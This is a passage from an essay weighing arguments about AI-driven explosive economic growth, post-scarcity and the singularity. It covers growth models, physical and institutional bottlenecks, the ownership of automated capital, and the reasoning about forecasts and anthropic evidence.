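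The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement to weak links. Both sides use much the same model but assume different rates of automation. The historical rates come from machines that mostly did one thing each, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a system that can learn any office job will automate work, though they are more useful for estimating how long firms take to reorganise.

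Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that would be automated last include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Rewiring is a matter of skill, so better robots could do it, but people may want a person to look after their children however good the robots are. That preference would hold down measured growth, but it wouldn't stop robots from building houses.

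The economist Pascual Restrepo models a future in which machines eventually do every task that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes this assumption for physical work, which is often harder for machines than reasoning. If computing power is finite and some physical tasks need a lot of it, firms will keep paying people to do them.

The need for people to check AI's work may also limit growth. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), growth depends less on the cost of automating work than on the cost of having people verify it. If an AI system does eight hours of work in a minute but someone needs an hour to check the result, the job gets done at most eight times faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly notes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. AI systems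 can check each other, and computers already check mathematical proofs, so this limit looks weakest where right answers are easy to recognise.

### Energy, chips and building time

Even an economy that needed no workers would need power stations, mines and chip factories. If output grew by 30% a year for ten years while the energy needed for each unit of output fell by 2% a year, energy use would rise about elevenfold.

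Construction time is also an obstacle to explosive growth. If a power station takes four years to build, an economy growing at 3% a year has to start building today for an economy 13% larger. At 30% growth, it has to build for one nearly three times as large. Robots could build faster than people, but concrete would still need time to set, and each new robot factory would need equipment from existing ones.

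People may also object to the construction of data centres. Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports that 79% of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum in August 2026 expected significant opposition from local communities, and 78% expected the expansion to push up electricity prices.

Davidson considered most of these limits in 2021 and put less than a 50% chance on any of them preventing 30% growth. He noted that China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, that managers already run companies growing at 30%, and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. Bacteria show that physics allows fast growth, but they live on food that already exists. China is a better example, though it could copy technology from richer countries. Davidson admitted that he had spent very little time on the question.

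### Institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that society will change only as fast as people and organisations do, even if AI keeps improving quickly. They call AI transformative and think it may come to automate AI research. Two of them made an earlier form of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

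Their main example is medicine. AI may well find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. In the weak-link formula, these regulated trials are the weak link. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes six, instant discovery shortens the process from ten years to six.

Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could speed up trials, for instance by simulating some of the testing on computers. Trials can be made faster. In 2020, companies overlapped the stages of their Covid vaccine trials and won authorisation within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. But that took a pandemic and a great deal of public money.

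Davidson argues that competition would overcome such limits, because the rewards for removing them would be huge and only one country would need to do so. Dafoe described the same mechanism for technology in general, and it is a good reason to doubt that rules will hold everywhere forever. But it doesn't mean the limits would be removed quickly, because a country that abolished drug trials would still have to persuade people to take the drugs.

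### The economy in 2026

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for whether explosive growth is approaching. In his model, such growth depends mainly on how well information and computing can replace other inputs. He reasoned that if they can, productivity growth should rise and a growing share of national income should go to the owners of capital, especially computers and software. In the version published in 2021, he used six such tests and concluded that a singularity was not near.

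Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's exercise every month, keeping three of his tests and adding others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, were both rising long before modern AI. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share in American business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. The tracker compares recent data with the level in 2010, so an old trend that continues can count as strong evidence. The indicators closest to the question, growth in output and growth in productivity, were neutral.

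According to Fortune (2026), the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, wrote in February that the AI take-off was "finally visible". He estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, against a yearly average of 1.4% over the past decade. His estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing. But one good year can have other causes, and by July his lab's tracker showed no break from recent levels.

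AI has been proving open theorems, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. In the weak-link model, it isn't surprising that this progress hasn't sped up economic growth, since mathematics and software are small parts of the economy. The model also implies that steady growth now can't rule out explosive growth later. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the path that leads to explosive growth and the one that leads to stagnation look the same for the next 75 years. Capital's share can even stay constant during explosive growth, so one of Nordhaus's tests could fail to detect it.

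### Forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates in 2024, calculating that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He assumed that about a fifth of American work is exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate less than a quarter of that within ten years, or about 4.6% of all work. If automation cuts the cost of that work by about 15% on average, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%, over the decade.

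Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, assumes AI with roughly the abilities it had in 2023, and leaves out any effect on research. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked no further ahead and doubted that anyone could forecast the effect on research productivity. Using a similar method with different assumptions, Aghion and Simon Bunel got between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate of what early chatbots could do for a firm, but it is little guide to the effect of machines that can do most jobs.

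Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. If that happened, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, while AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

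These are very low numbers for a world in which machines can do nearly everything. Respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or slow adoption might delay its use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, lists the economists' reasons, which include energy, chips, construction time and the decades firms took to benefit from electricity. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI may not settle the argument.

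Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are optimistic about the technology and still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Ben Moll and Alex Imas, both economists, accept that a textbook model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce an explosion. In their view five things would all have to be true for it to happen soon:

- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
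- People keep spending on what machines make, instead of moving their money to goods that need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively too.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% makes people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They consider 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline. Amodei has spoken of 10% to 15%, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to prepare for the economy to double within a year some time in the 2030s.

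They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, for example if output per person grew by 12% in a year.

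## What would stay scarce

The last step of the thesis is that output becomes so large that scarcity ends. Explosive growth alone would not end scarcity, because a country's total output can rise enormously while some goods stay limited and some people receive very little.

People also mean different things by the end of scarcity. In the modest sense, everyone can have the basics of life and most other goods with little or no labour. A 2026 column in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun points out that "post-scarcity" originally meant roughly this. Some technologists now mean something much stronger, an end to nearly all physical scarcity. Some objections defeat the strong version but barely weaken the modest one.

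### From Marx to Bookchin

Karl Marx's 1875 notes on a German socialist programme describe a later stage of communism in which production would be abundant enough for people to receive goods according to their needs. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin built a political theory on a similar idea in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971). According to the Kyunghyang Shinmun column, both men believed that technology could create abundance, but that the abundance would not reach everyone while capitalists owned the technology, so ownership had to change.

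The economist John Maynard Keynes worried much less about ownership. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written early in the Depression, he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century, if there were no important wars or increases in population. He thought people would then work perhaps 15 hours a week, mostly to keep themselves contented.

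Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying such needs puts them above other people. He thought everyone might satisfy their absolute needs quite soon, but accepted that relative needs might be insatiable. His forecast of a short working week assumes that people will stop working for more once they have met their absolute needs.

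### Why the fifteen-hour week didn't arrive

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts checked both of Keynes's predictions against British data in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021). He found that output per person in 2011 was just over five times its 1931 level, so Keynes's income prediction came true 20 years early. But men's working hours fell only from 2,500 a year to 1,840, whereas a 15-hour week would be 780.

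Britons could have afforded something close to Keynes's week. If everyone's annual hours had fallen in the same proportion, from 1,840 to 780, and output had fallen with them, income per person in 2011 would still have been more than twice its 1931 level. Instead, people chose, or had to accept, longer hours and higher incomes.

Economists offer several reasons why people still work more than Keynes predicted. A higher wage lets people afford more time off, but it also means they give up more pay for each hour off, and Keynes seems to have underestimated the second effect. Companies also kept inventing new things to buy, and people spent more to keep up with their neighbours. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, argues in *Labor's Paradise Lost* (Project Syndicate, 2012) that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after 1980. Inequality probably explains only part of the long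 hours, because the best-educated British men gained a good deal and still worked slightly longer in 2014 than in 1974, while the least educated worked less.

Crafts adds that Keynes overlooked retirement. A 20-year-old man could expect fewer than 5 years of it in 1931 and more than 16 in 2011. Over a lifetime, the time men could expect to have outside paid work and sleep rose by 58%. Crafts estimates that a 15-hour week with 1930s expectations about lifespan would have implied a rise of 53%. But men also do far more housework now, so their leisure rose by 42%, against the 56.5% Keynes might have expected. Longer retirements also give people a reason to keep working, because they have to save for them.

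A fivefold rise in income brought much more free time, but people still worked for a living. This is evidence against the idea that people automatically stop working once they are rich by their grandparents' standards. It doesn't show what they would do if machines did all the work.

### Whether intelligence can replace everything else

The writer Tomas Pueyo argues for the strong version in *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*. He traces the cost of food back to its sources. Farmers need land and fertiliser. Making fertiliser takes energy and mined rock, and transporting food takes trucks, which require more energy, materials and work. He concludes that only four things are scarce: land, raw materials, energy and human work.

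Pueyo then argues that intelligence can replace each of them. He says human work is already mostly intelligence. Better technology makes energy cheaper, and cheap energy could turn common elements into rare ones and power the lights of indoor farms, which need little land. If he is right, prices fall towards the cost of energy, and then the cost of energy falls too.

His best evidence is artificial light. In 1800, people had to work about five hours to buy an hour of light, and today they have to work less than a second. Hardly anyone in a rich country goes without light because of the price, so light is already post-scarce in the modest sense.

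Growing food under lamps would be harder. If crops turn about 1.5% of the lamps' electricity into food energy, growing 2,500 kilocalories of food a day for one person takes nearly 200 kilowatt-hours, about as much energy as an average American uses each day for all purposes. That electricity would cost about $29 a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 29 cents a day at a hundredth of that price. Indoor farming could therefore end the scarcity of farmland only if energy became extremely cheap first.

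In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) measures abundance by falling prices and hopes to make intelligence and energy "too cheap to meter", until all physical goods are as cheap as pencils. He proposes raising everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiplying that by 1,000. This is impossible in practice on Earth, because eight billion people using energy at that rate would release more than half as much heat as the planet absorbs from the sun, which would warm it by roughly 30°C. Energy could still become far cheaper than it is now, but people would have to ration it in some way.

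Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, goes further. In November 2025 he said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, like growing your own vegetables when you could buy them at a shop, according to Fortune. Fortune reported in January that he has also said people won't need to save for retirement, and that everyone will have a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income". In June 2026, as SpaceX's stock market listing made him the first trillionaire, he said again that money would stop being relevant. According to Rogelberg's summary in *Despite his new trillionaire status* (2026), Musk reasons that robots will make goods faster than the money supply grows, so prices will fall.

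Money would still matter if robots did all the work and prices fell, because people also use it to decide who gets the house by the sea and which projects get the electricity. In an interview that Fortune quoted, Musk calls money a "database for labor allocation". An economy without workers could do without money if that were its only use.

The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune that she agrees with Musk about full automation but doubts his timeline, because robots are still expensive and specialised. Tesla's own humanoid robot has had repeated production delays. Someone who stops saving for retirement because of Musk's forecast would be taking a much bigger risk than Musk is.

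Musk and Andreessen don't agree, either. Andreessen thinks that human wants are infinite and that there will always be jobs. So he promises very cheap goods, while Musk promises that people will no longer have to work to get them.

### Goods that only some people can have

Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that as societies get richer, more of the extra goods are ones that not everybody can have. He called these goods positional, and included goods, services and jobs that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" as well as those that crowding spoils, such as a quiet beach. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth, however much the economy produces.

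People seem to value exclusivity for its own sake. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas describes experiments in which people offered about twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off.

In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2016) accepts that some goods are limited, citing Hirsch's examples of holiday homes in the Hamptons and places at Harvard, but thinks Hirsch drew a needlessly gloomy conclusion. Positional goods like these rule out an end to all scarcity, because no technology can put everyone first. But a person can be fed, housed and healthy without a place at Harvard, so positional goods do little to weaken the modest version of post-scarcity.

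Location is more serious because everyone needs somewhere to live. Suppose a household spends $35,000 a year on goods and $15,000 on rent, in a city that can't add any homes. If goods become a hundred times cheaper and rent stays the same, the goods cost $350, but the household's old way of life still costs $15,350, which is only 3.3 times cheaper.

The effect on rents depends on how people spend the money they save. If they keep spending 30% of their income on housing, rents stay the same. If they soon have as many goods as they want, they bid up rents on the best homes. The table assumes a household income of $50,000 throughout, and its last column assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between goods and housing.

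| | Before | Housing stays at 30% of spending | People bid up rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $15,000 | $15,000 | $44,000 |
| Spending on goods | $35,000 | $35,000 | $6,000 |
| Quantity of goods | 1 | 100 times | 17 times |

In the last case, tenants have 17 times as many goods but pay nearly three times the rent for the same homes. The extra $29,000 goes to landlords. A tenant who lost their wages would find it much harder to live in the city than before, even though goods are nearly free.

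The example depends on the number of homes staying fixed, but cheap robots could build upwards, and people who no longer commute could live almost anywhere. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they expect cheap suburban houses to be poor investments in an automated economy. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* argues instead that housing could absorb a lot of the new wealth, as it does in rich countries today. The outcome depends largely on how many people live in cities for the jobs and how many to be near other people. Either way, everyone could have a decent home somewhere even if good locations stayed scarce.

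### Human company and new wants

Imas thinks human involvement will also stay scarce. Starbucks spent years automating its cafés, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. He expects people to spend more of their income on teaching, care, hospitality and other work where they value the person as well as the result. The share of American workers who farm has fallen from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now. As food became cheap, people spent their money elsewhere. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and that falling relative prices explain the rest.

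On average, people can't receive more hours of one-to-one human attention than people give. If everyone worked Keynes's 15 hours a week looking after someone else, each person would get an average of 15 hours of attention, and anyone with a full-time human tutor and a full-time human nurse would leave less for others. Machines might teach and nurse well enough to meet the basic need, but human attention would still be limited.

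Trammell doubts that this will keep many people in paid work. Replying to Imas, he pointed out that rich people have always spent more on human performers, yet we still spend almost nothing on them, though we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that once people had enough horses, yoghurt and yurts, they would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented more things to buy. In the same interview, Imas said that performers are the wrong comparison, and that a better one is a doctor who delivers a diagnosis after machines have done the rest of the job. Nobody has good data on how much people would pay to keep a person in such jobs.

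If Trammell is right, wants grow as quickly as the means to satisfy them. Computing gives some evidence on both sides. For decades, the price of computation fell so fast that the share of the economy spent on it declined. But Patel said that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. He attributed the increase to smarter AI models, which had made each chip more useful. So intelligence may not become too cheap to meter while people keep finding more valuable uses for it.

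The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh thinks that machines can meet everyone's basic needs, but that money will still matter as long as people compare themselves with their neighbours. Keynes made the same distinction. People whose basic needs are met can still be dissatisfied for ever if their wants keep growing.

### What Bostrom leaves scarce

Nick Bostrom, whose completion conjecture began the chain of argument, considers its end point in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and reach technological maturity, the point at which they have nearly every capability that technology can provide. Human labour would then be obsolete, and people could reshape their own nature.

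He describes several kinds of utopia on the way there. According to the blogger Daniel Smith, the first has better government and culture, the second has abundant resources that people still have to work to use, and in the third nobody needs to work. Scott Alexander notes in his Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* that most earlier utopias were of the first kind. They still had scarcity, but the government shared things out fairly.

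Some things would stay scarce even in the most advanced of these worlds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom makes an exception for positional goods, such as winning a contest that others also want to win. The Economist adds land, since settling space would provide much more room but not an infinite amount. It therefore finds the label "post-scarcity" slightly misleading.

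If people could change their own nature, they might remove the wish to outrank each other. That would end positional scarcity by reducing demand, since nobody can increase the supply of first places. But Trammell argues that people who never feel they have enough will save more than the rest and eventually own most of the wealth. If so, a few people who kept their ambition could affect demand more than the many who gave it up.

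### Who owns the machines

Until now, people who owned no machines have still gained from them. Extra machines are worth less when there are too few people to use them, as with Davidson's laptops. Trammell and Patel explain that as owners buy more machines, each machine therefore earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Wages have stayed at around 60% of income for a very long time. A robot that replaces the worker needs nobody to use it, so Trammell and Patel expect owners' share of income to approach 100% when robots can do everything.

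Workers can receive a smaller share of output without becoming poorer. If output rose a hundredfold and wages fell from 60% of output to 1%, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. If wages fell to 0.1% of output, however, total wages would drop to a sixth of their present level. People without capital could then be destitute in an economy a hundred times as rich, unless falling prices or transfers made up the difference.

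Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might reach 0.95 after full automation, and keep rising if the rich save more and earn higher returns. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is combining foreign machines with their own cheap labour.

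Andreessen reasonably answers some of this by citing William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to everyone else. Cheap goods do help the poor, and if food cost a hundredth of what it does now, even a small charity could feed a lot of people. But the estimate comes from an economy in which most customers earned wages. Low prices are little help to someone with no income, particularly if rent hasn't fallen.

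*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, by the economist Brian Albrecht (2026), identifies two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay. The first is that labour's share of income will go to zero, and the second is that only a progressive global tax on capital could then stop inequality from becoming extreme. Imas thinks labour's share may fall but demand for human services will keep it above zero. The second claim looks too strong if the aim is to prevent poverty rather than inequality. If world output per person grew tenfold, a tenth of it, shared equally, would give everybody today's average income.

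Collecting that tenth could be difficult because owners can move machines to another country more easily than workers can move their families. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors put all their new money into the country with the lower tax, it would have twice as much capital as its rival after around a decade at returns of 5% a year, and within a year at returns of 100%. Land can't move, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them would not raise enough to stop the spiral.

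Of all the objections, the scarcity of natural resources most directly threatens the modest version of post-scarcity, because it could leave some people without basic necessities. Trammell and Patel think the share of income going to natural resources will presumably rise to 100% eventually, as solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though this may take a very long time. People who owned nothing would then be bidding against the owners of the robots for the land and energy they need to live.

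Several people have proposed ways to share the gains. Musk talks about a "universal high income" but hasn't explained how it would work. Sam Altman used to support a basic income and now favours "collective ownership". Andreessen opposes a basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals". Imas worries that people who live on a government cheque will be at the mercy of whoever is in power, so he sees advantages in giving everyone shares, although it is hard to know which companies will do well. Trammell suggests that governments could raise a broad tax, buy shares with it and hand them out. These proposals share Bookchin's premise that who benefits depends on who owns the machines.

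Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work. Marinescu is less hopeful. She expects the winners to ask afterwards why they should pay for other people's problems. But she also says nobody yet knows who the winners will be, which is a good reason to agree on the rules before anyone finds out.

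## What a single history can prove

Some critics who call the thesis speculation think a single history is too little evidence for such a large claim. Others suspect that its supporters would believe it whatever the evidence.

### The charge of speculation

Thorstad doubts that AI could improve quickly for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. He also argues that people should believe an extraordinary claim, meaning one that was very unlikely before anyone looked at the evidence, only if the evidence for it is correspondingly strong. He doesn't deny that an explosion is physically possible, but he thinks that showing this, or offering a few suggestive considerations, isn't enough.

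Suppose someone gives a singularity a 1 in 1,000 chance, then learns of evidence that is 20 times as likely if a singularity is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate rises to only about 2%. Someone who started at 1 in 10 would end up at 69% on the same evidence. Thorstad's rule is sound, but it doesn't determine the starting probability. He thinks growth of this kind is implausible enough to justify a very low one, while someone impressed by Hanson's two past jumps in economic growth would choose a higher one.

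In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes a habit he calls foreshortening the conditional. A speaker starts with something that might happen, begins to treat it as something that will happen, and ends by demanding action. In one of his examples, it is reasonable to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some enthusiasts treat anyone who questions the research today as complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water if global warming continues, which led people to ask whether the warming would continue and whether they could stop it.

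He also distinguishes what the laws of nature allow from what people can build. David Deutsch may be right that people with the right knowledge can build anything those laws allow, but that condition is hard to meet for survivors who have lost their libraries.

Nordmann (2008) also objects to extrapolation, and in *Singular Simplicity* he doubts that progress has sped up at all. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. He thinks the changes since his own birth in 1956 have mattered much less. This is a fair point about daily life, but it depends on which inventions he counts, just as Kurzweil's argument depended on which milestones he chose.

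Nordmann mocks one forecast about links between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40, so enthusiasts expected such links to be as fast as speech by 2020. They were wrong about the date, but in 2023 Stanford researchers used brain implants to decode the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, a bit under half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was too dismissive when he called the idea a "fantastic vision".

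The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, questions both Kurzweil's evidence and his motives in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, he points out that one of Kurzweil's best-known charts shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. He also describes how Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his dead father's belongings and expects AI to recreate his father from them. In his review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) compares AI's prophets with the alchemists who won the support of Renaissance kings. He complains that people now debate AI using "speculative depictions of speculative futures" that Vinge, Kurzweil and others developed long before today's systems existed.

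A motive like Kurzweil's is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't make his conclusion false. Farrell accepts that such visions may even have helped bring about the recent breakthroughs.

Some philosophers go further and call belief in the singularity a kind of faith. They compare it with belief in miracles, because both concern events that would matter enormously, that nobody can observe, and that are far away in time. People could justify such a belief with a deduction from nearly certain premises or with solid evidence. These critics think believers in the singularity have neither, since it isn't even certain that people can build AI as intelligent as themselves. They don't conclude that the singularity won't happen.

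Vinge replied that pure deduction has little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. That seems right, since nobody can deduce that there will be a harvest next year. But his reply defends only people who treat the singularity as one scenario among several, as Vinge himself had come to do. It doesn't defend calling the singularity inevitable, because that claims the certainty the critics say is missing.

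### Sceptics make forecasts too

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that understanding "does not obey Moore's Law". People gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against the world, which is often slow. The objection still holds up, because AI researchers still have to wait for experiments and drug companies for trials.

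Pinker also wrote that the AI of the time could handle only problems that needed no step-by-step or abstract reasoning, and was nowhere near general intelligence. AI systems now prove previously unproven theorems, which takes a great deal of both kinds of reasoning. His description may have been correct for the systems of the time, but it was a poor guide to later ones.

Other sceptics made explicit forecasts. *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post, predicted that no machine would pass a strong version of the Turing test in its writer's lifetime. In this test, judges hold written conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. In 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that when they told GPT-4.5 to play a character, judges who had talked for five minutes to both it and a person picked it as the human 73% of the time. A strong version would give expert judges much longer,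 but predicting that machines will fail it for decades now seems risky. *The Singularity Is Far* is more careful, allowing that people might build superintelligent AI within a century but considering this less likely than many enthusiasts suppose.

In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), the science writer John Horgan recalls being the "token skeptic" at a singularity conference in 2008. He admits that ChatGPT surprised him, but he stands by his criticism, partly because he sees no breakthroughs since then against cancer or mental illness. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, but much of that came from people smoking less, so it is only a partial answer to Horgan.

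Extrapolating from curves has misled both sides. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini, gives an example from each. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production in the early 1900s and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

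So someone who rejects the singularity needs reasons too. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen says that putting the chance of human-level AI within a century at 1% means claiming a deep understanding of how human thought works, which nobody has. He warns against overconfidence in both directions. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely sure they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

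Nielsen breaks the singularity into three steps and gives the range of probabilities he thinks a reasonable person could assign to each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Link | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| People build human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| It quickly makes itself far more intelligent | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| This transforms the world beyond recognition | 0.2 | 0.9 |
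| All three | 0.002 | 0.73 |

He wrote this before 2011. If we now treat the first link as certain, the range becomes 2% to 81%, which is still wide.

One reader objected that this method would give a sizable probability to a teacup floating in space, because nobody has looked. Nielsen replied that a teapot orbiting Saturn is very unlikely, because people know how few spacecraft have gone there and how carefully engineers weighed them. On his view, a moderate probability is right only when people really don't know.

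Fisher and Severini think the dispute is mostly a disagreement about history. People who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it give different answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. They say none of the answers can be proved scientifically, and that people who are certain of transformation have the most to prove.

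Their claim seems too strong for the question about progress. They describe progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, and for AI research, economists can at least try to measure which is ahead by estimating the returns to research. The claim works much better for the question of what would happen to any intelligent species, because measurements from one history can't answer that question.

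They also warn that if enough powerful companies and governments think advanced AI is certain, each will race to build it first, and their racing may make it happen. Nordmann makes a similar point about Moore's law, which came true partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. If advanced AI came about this way, it would have depended on what people happened to believe, which is a problem for the claim that it was inevitable.

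### What our own success tells us

Suppose hypothesis A gives each intelligent species a 99% chance of eventually building computers, and hypothesis B gives each a 1% chance. We have built computers, which is 99 times as likely under A as under B, so anyone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now be 99% sure of A.

This reasoning fails if only species that succeed contain people who can look at a computer and ask the question. Everyone who asks would then find that their species succeeded, whether A or B is true. The evidence would be equally likely under both hypotheses, so the ratio would fall from 99:1 to 1:1.

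Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right because they disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a species like ours and the same number of people. Under A, 990 of the species build computers, and under B only 10 do.

| Rule | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| Treat yourself as a random person among those who have computers | 1 to 1 |
| Treat yourself as a random person among everyone on all the planets | 99 to 1 |
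| Favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many people it puts in your position | 99 to 1 |

The first two rows are versions of what Nick Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption and differ only in which people they count. The last row is the self-indication assumption, which favours A because A puts 99 times as many people in our position.

A story from the philosopher John Leslie supports A. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner couldn't have noticed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Against A, Bostrom imagines two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many people as the other. Under the self-indication assumption, a philosopher could tell physicists that the larger theory was almost certainly true and that they didn't need to run an experiment, which most people find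 absurd.

Restricting the group to people who already have computers looks arbitrary. Nobody can live on a planet where life never began, but people can live without computers and still wonder about thinking machines. Aristotle imagined looms that wove by themselves. So the selection effect is much stronger for the origin of life than for the steps from farming to computers.

Even the 99 to 1 ratio gives little support to inevitability. A makes our success only 1.65 times as likely as a third hypothesis that gives each species a 60% chance. One success can count heavily against the idea that computers are a fluke, but it hardly helps distinguish "nearly certain" from "more likely than not". Neither the singularity nor post-scarcity has happened yet, so for those we don't have even one success to reason from.

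### The silent sky

Other planets could provide evidence that our own history can't. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a species that spread at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Astronomers have found no sign that any species has done this.

Suppose N other species in the galaxy reached our stage long ago, and each had a chance p of expanding in a way that astronomers would notice. The chance of a silent sky is

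(1 − p)ᴺ.

If each of 100 intelligent species had a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that none did would be 37%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The absence of any sign of other species is therefore very strong evidence against the idea that intelligent species are common and nearly always expand. But if there are no other species, it is no evidence of how likely a species is to expand. Species might also reach post-scarcity and stay at home, although a single group that chose to expand would be enough to make them visible.

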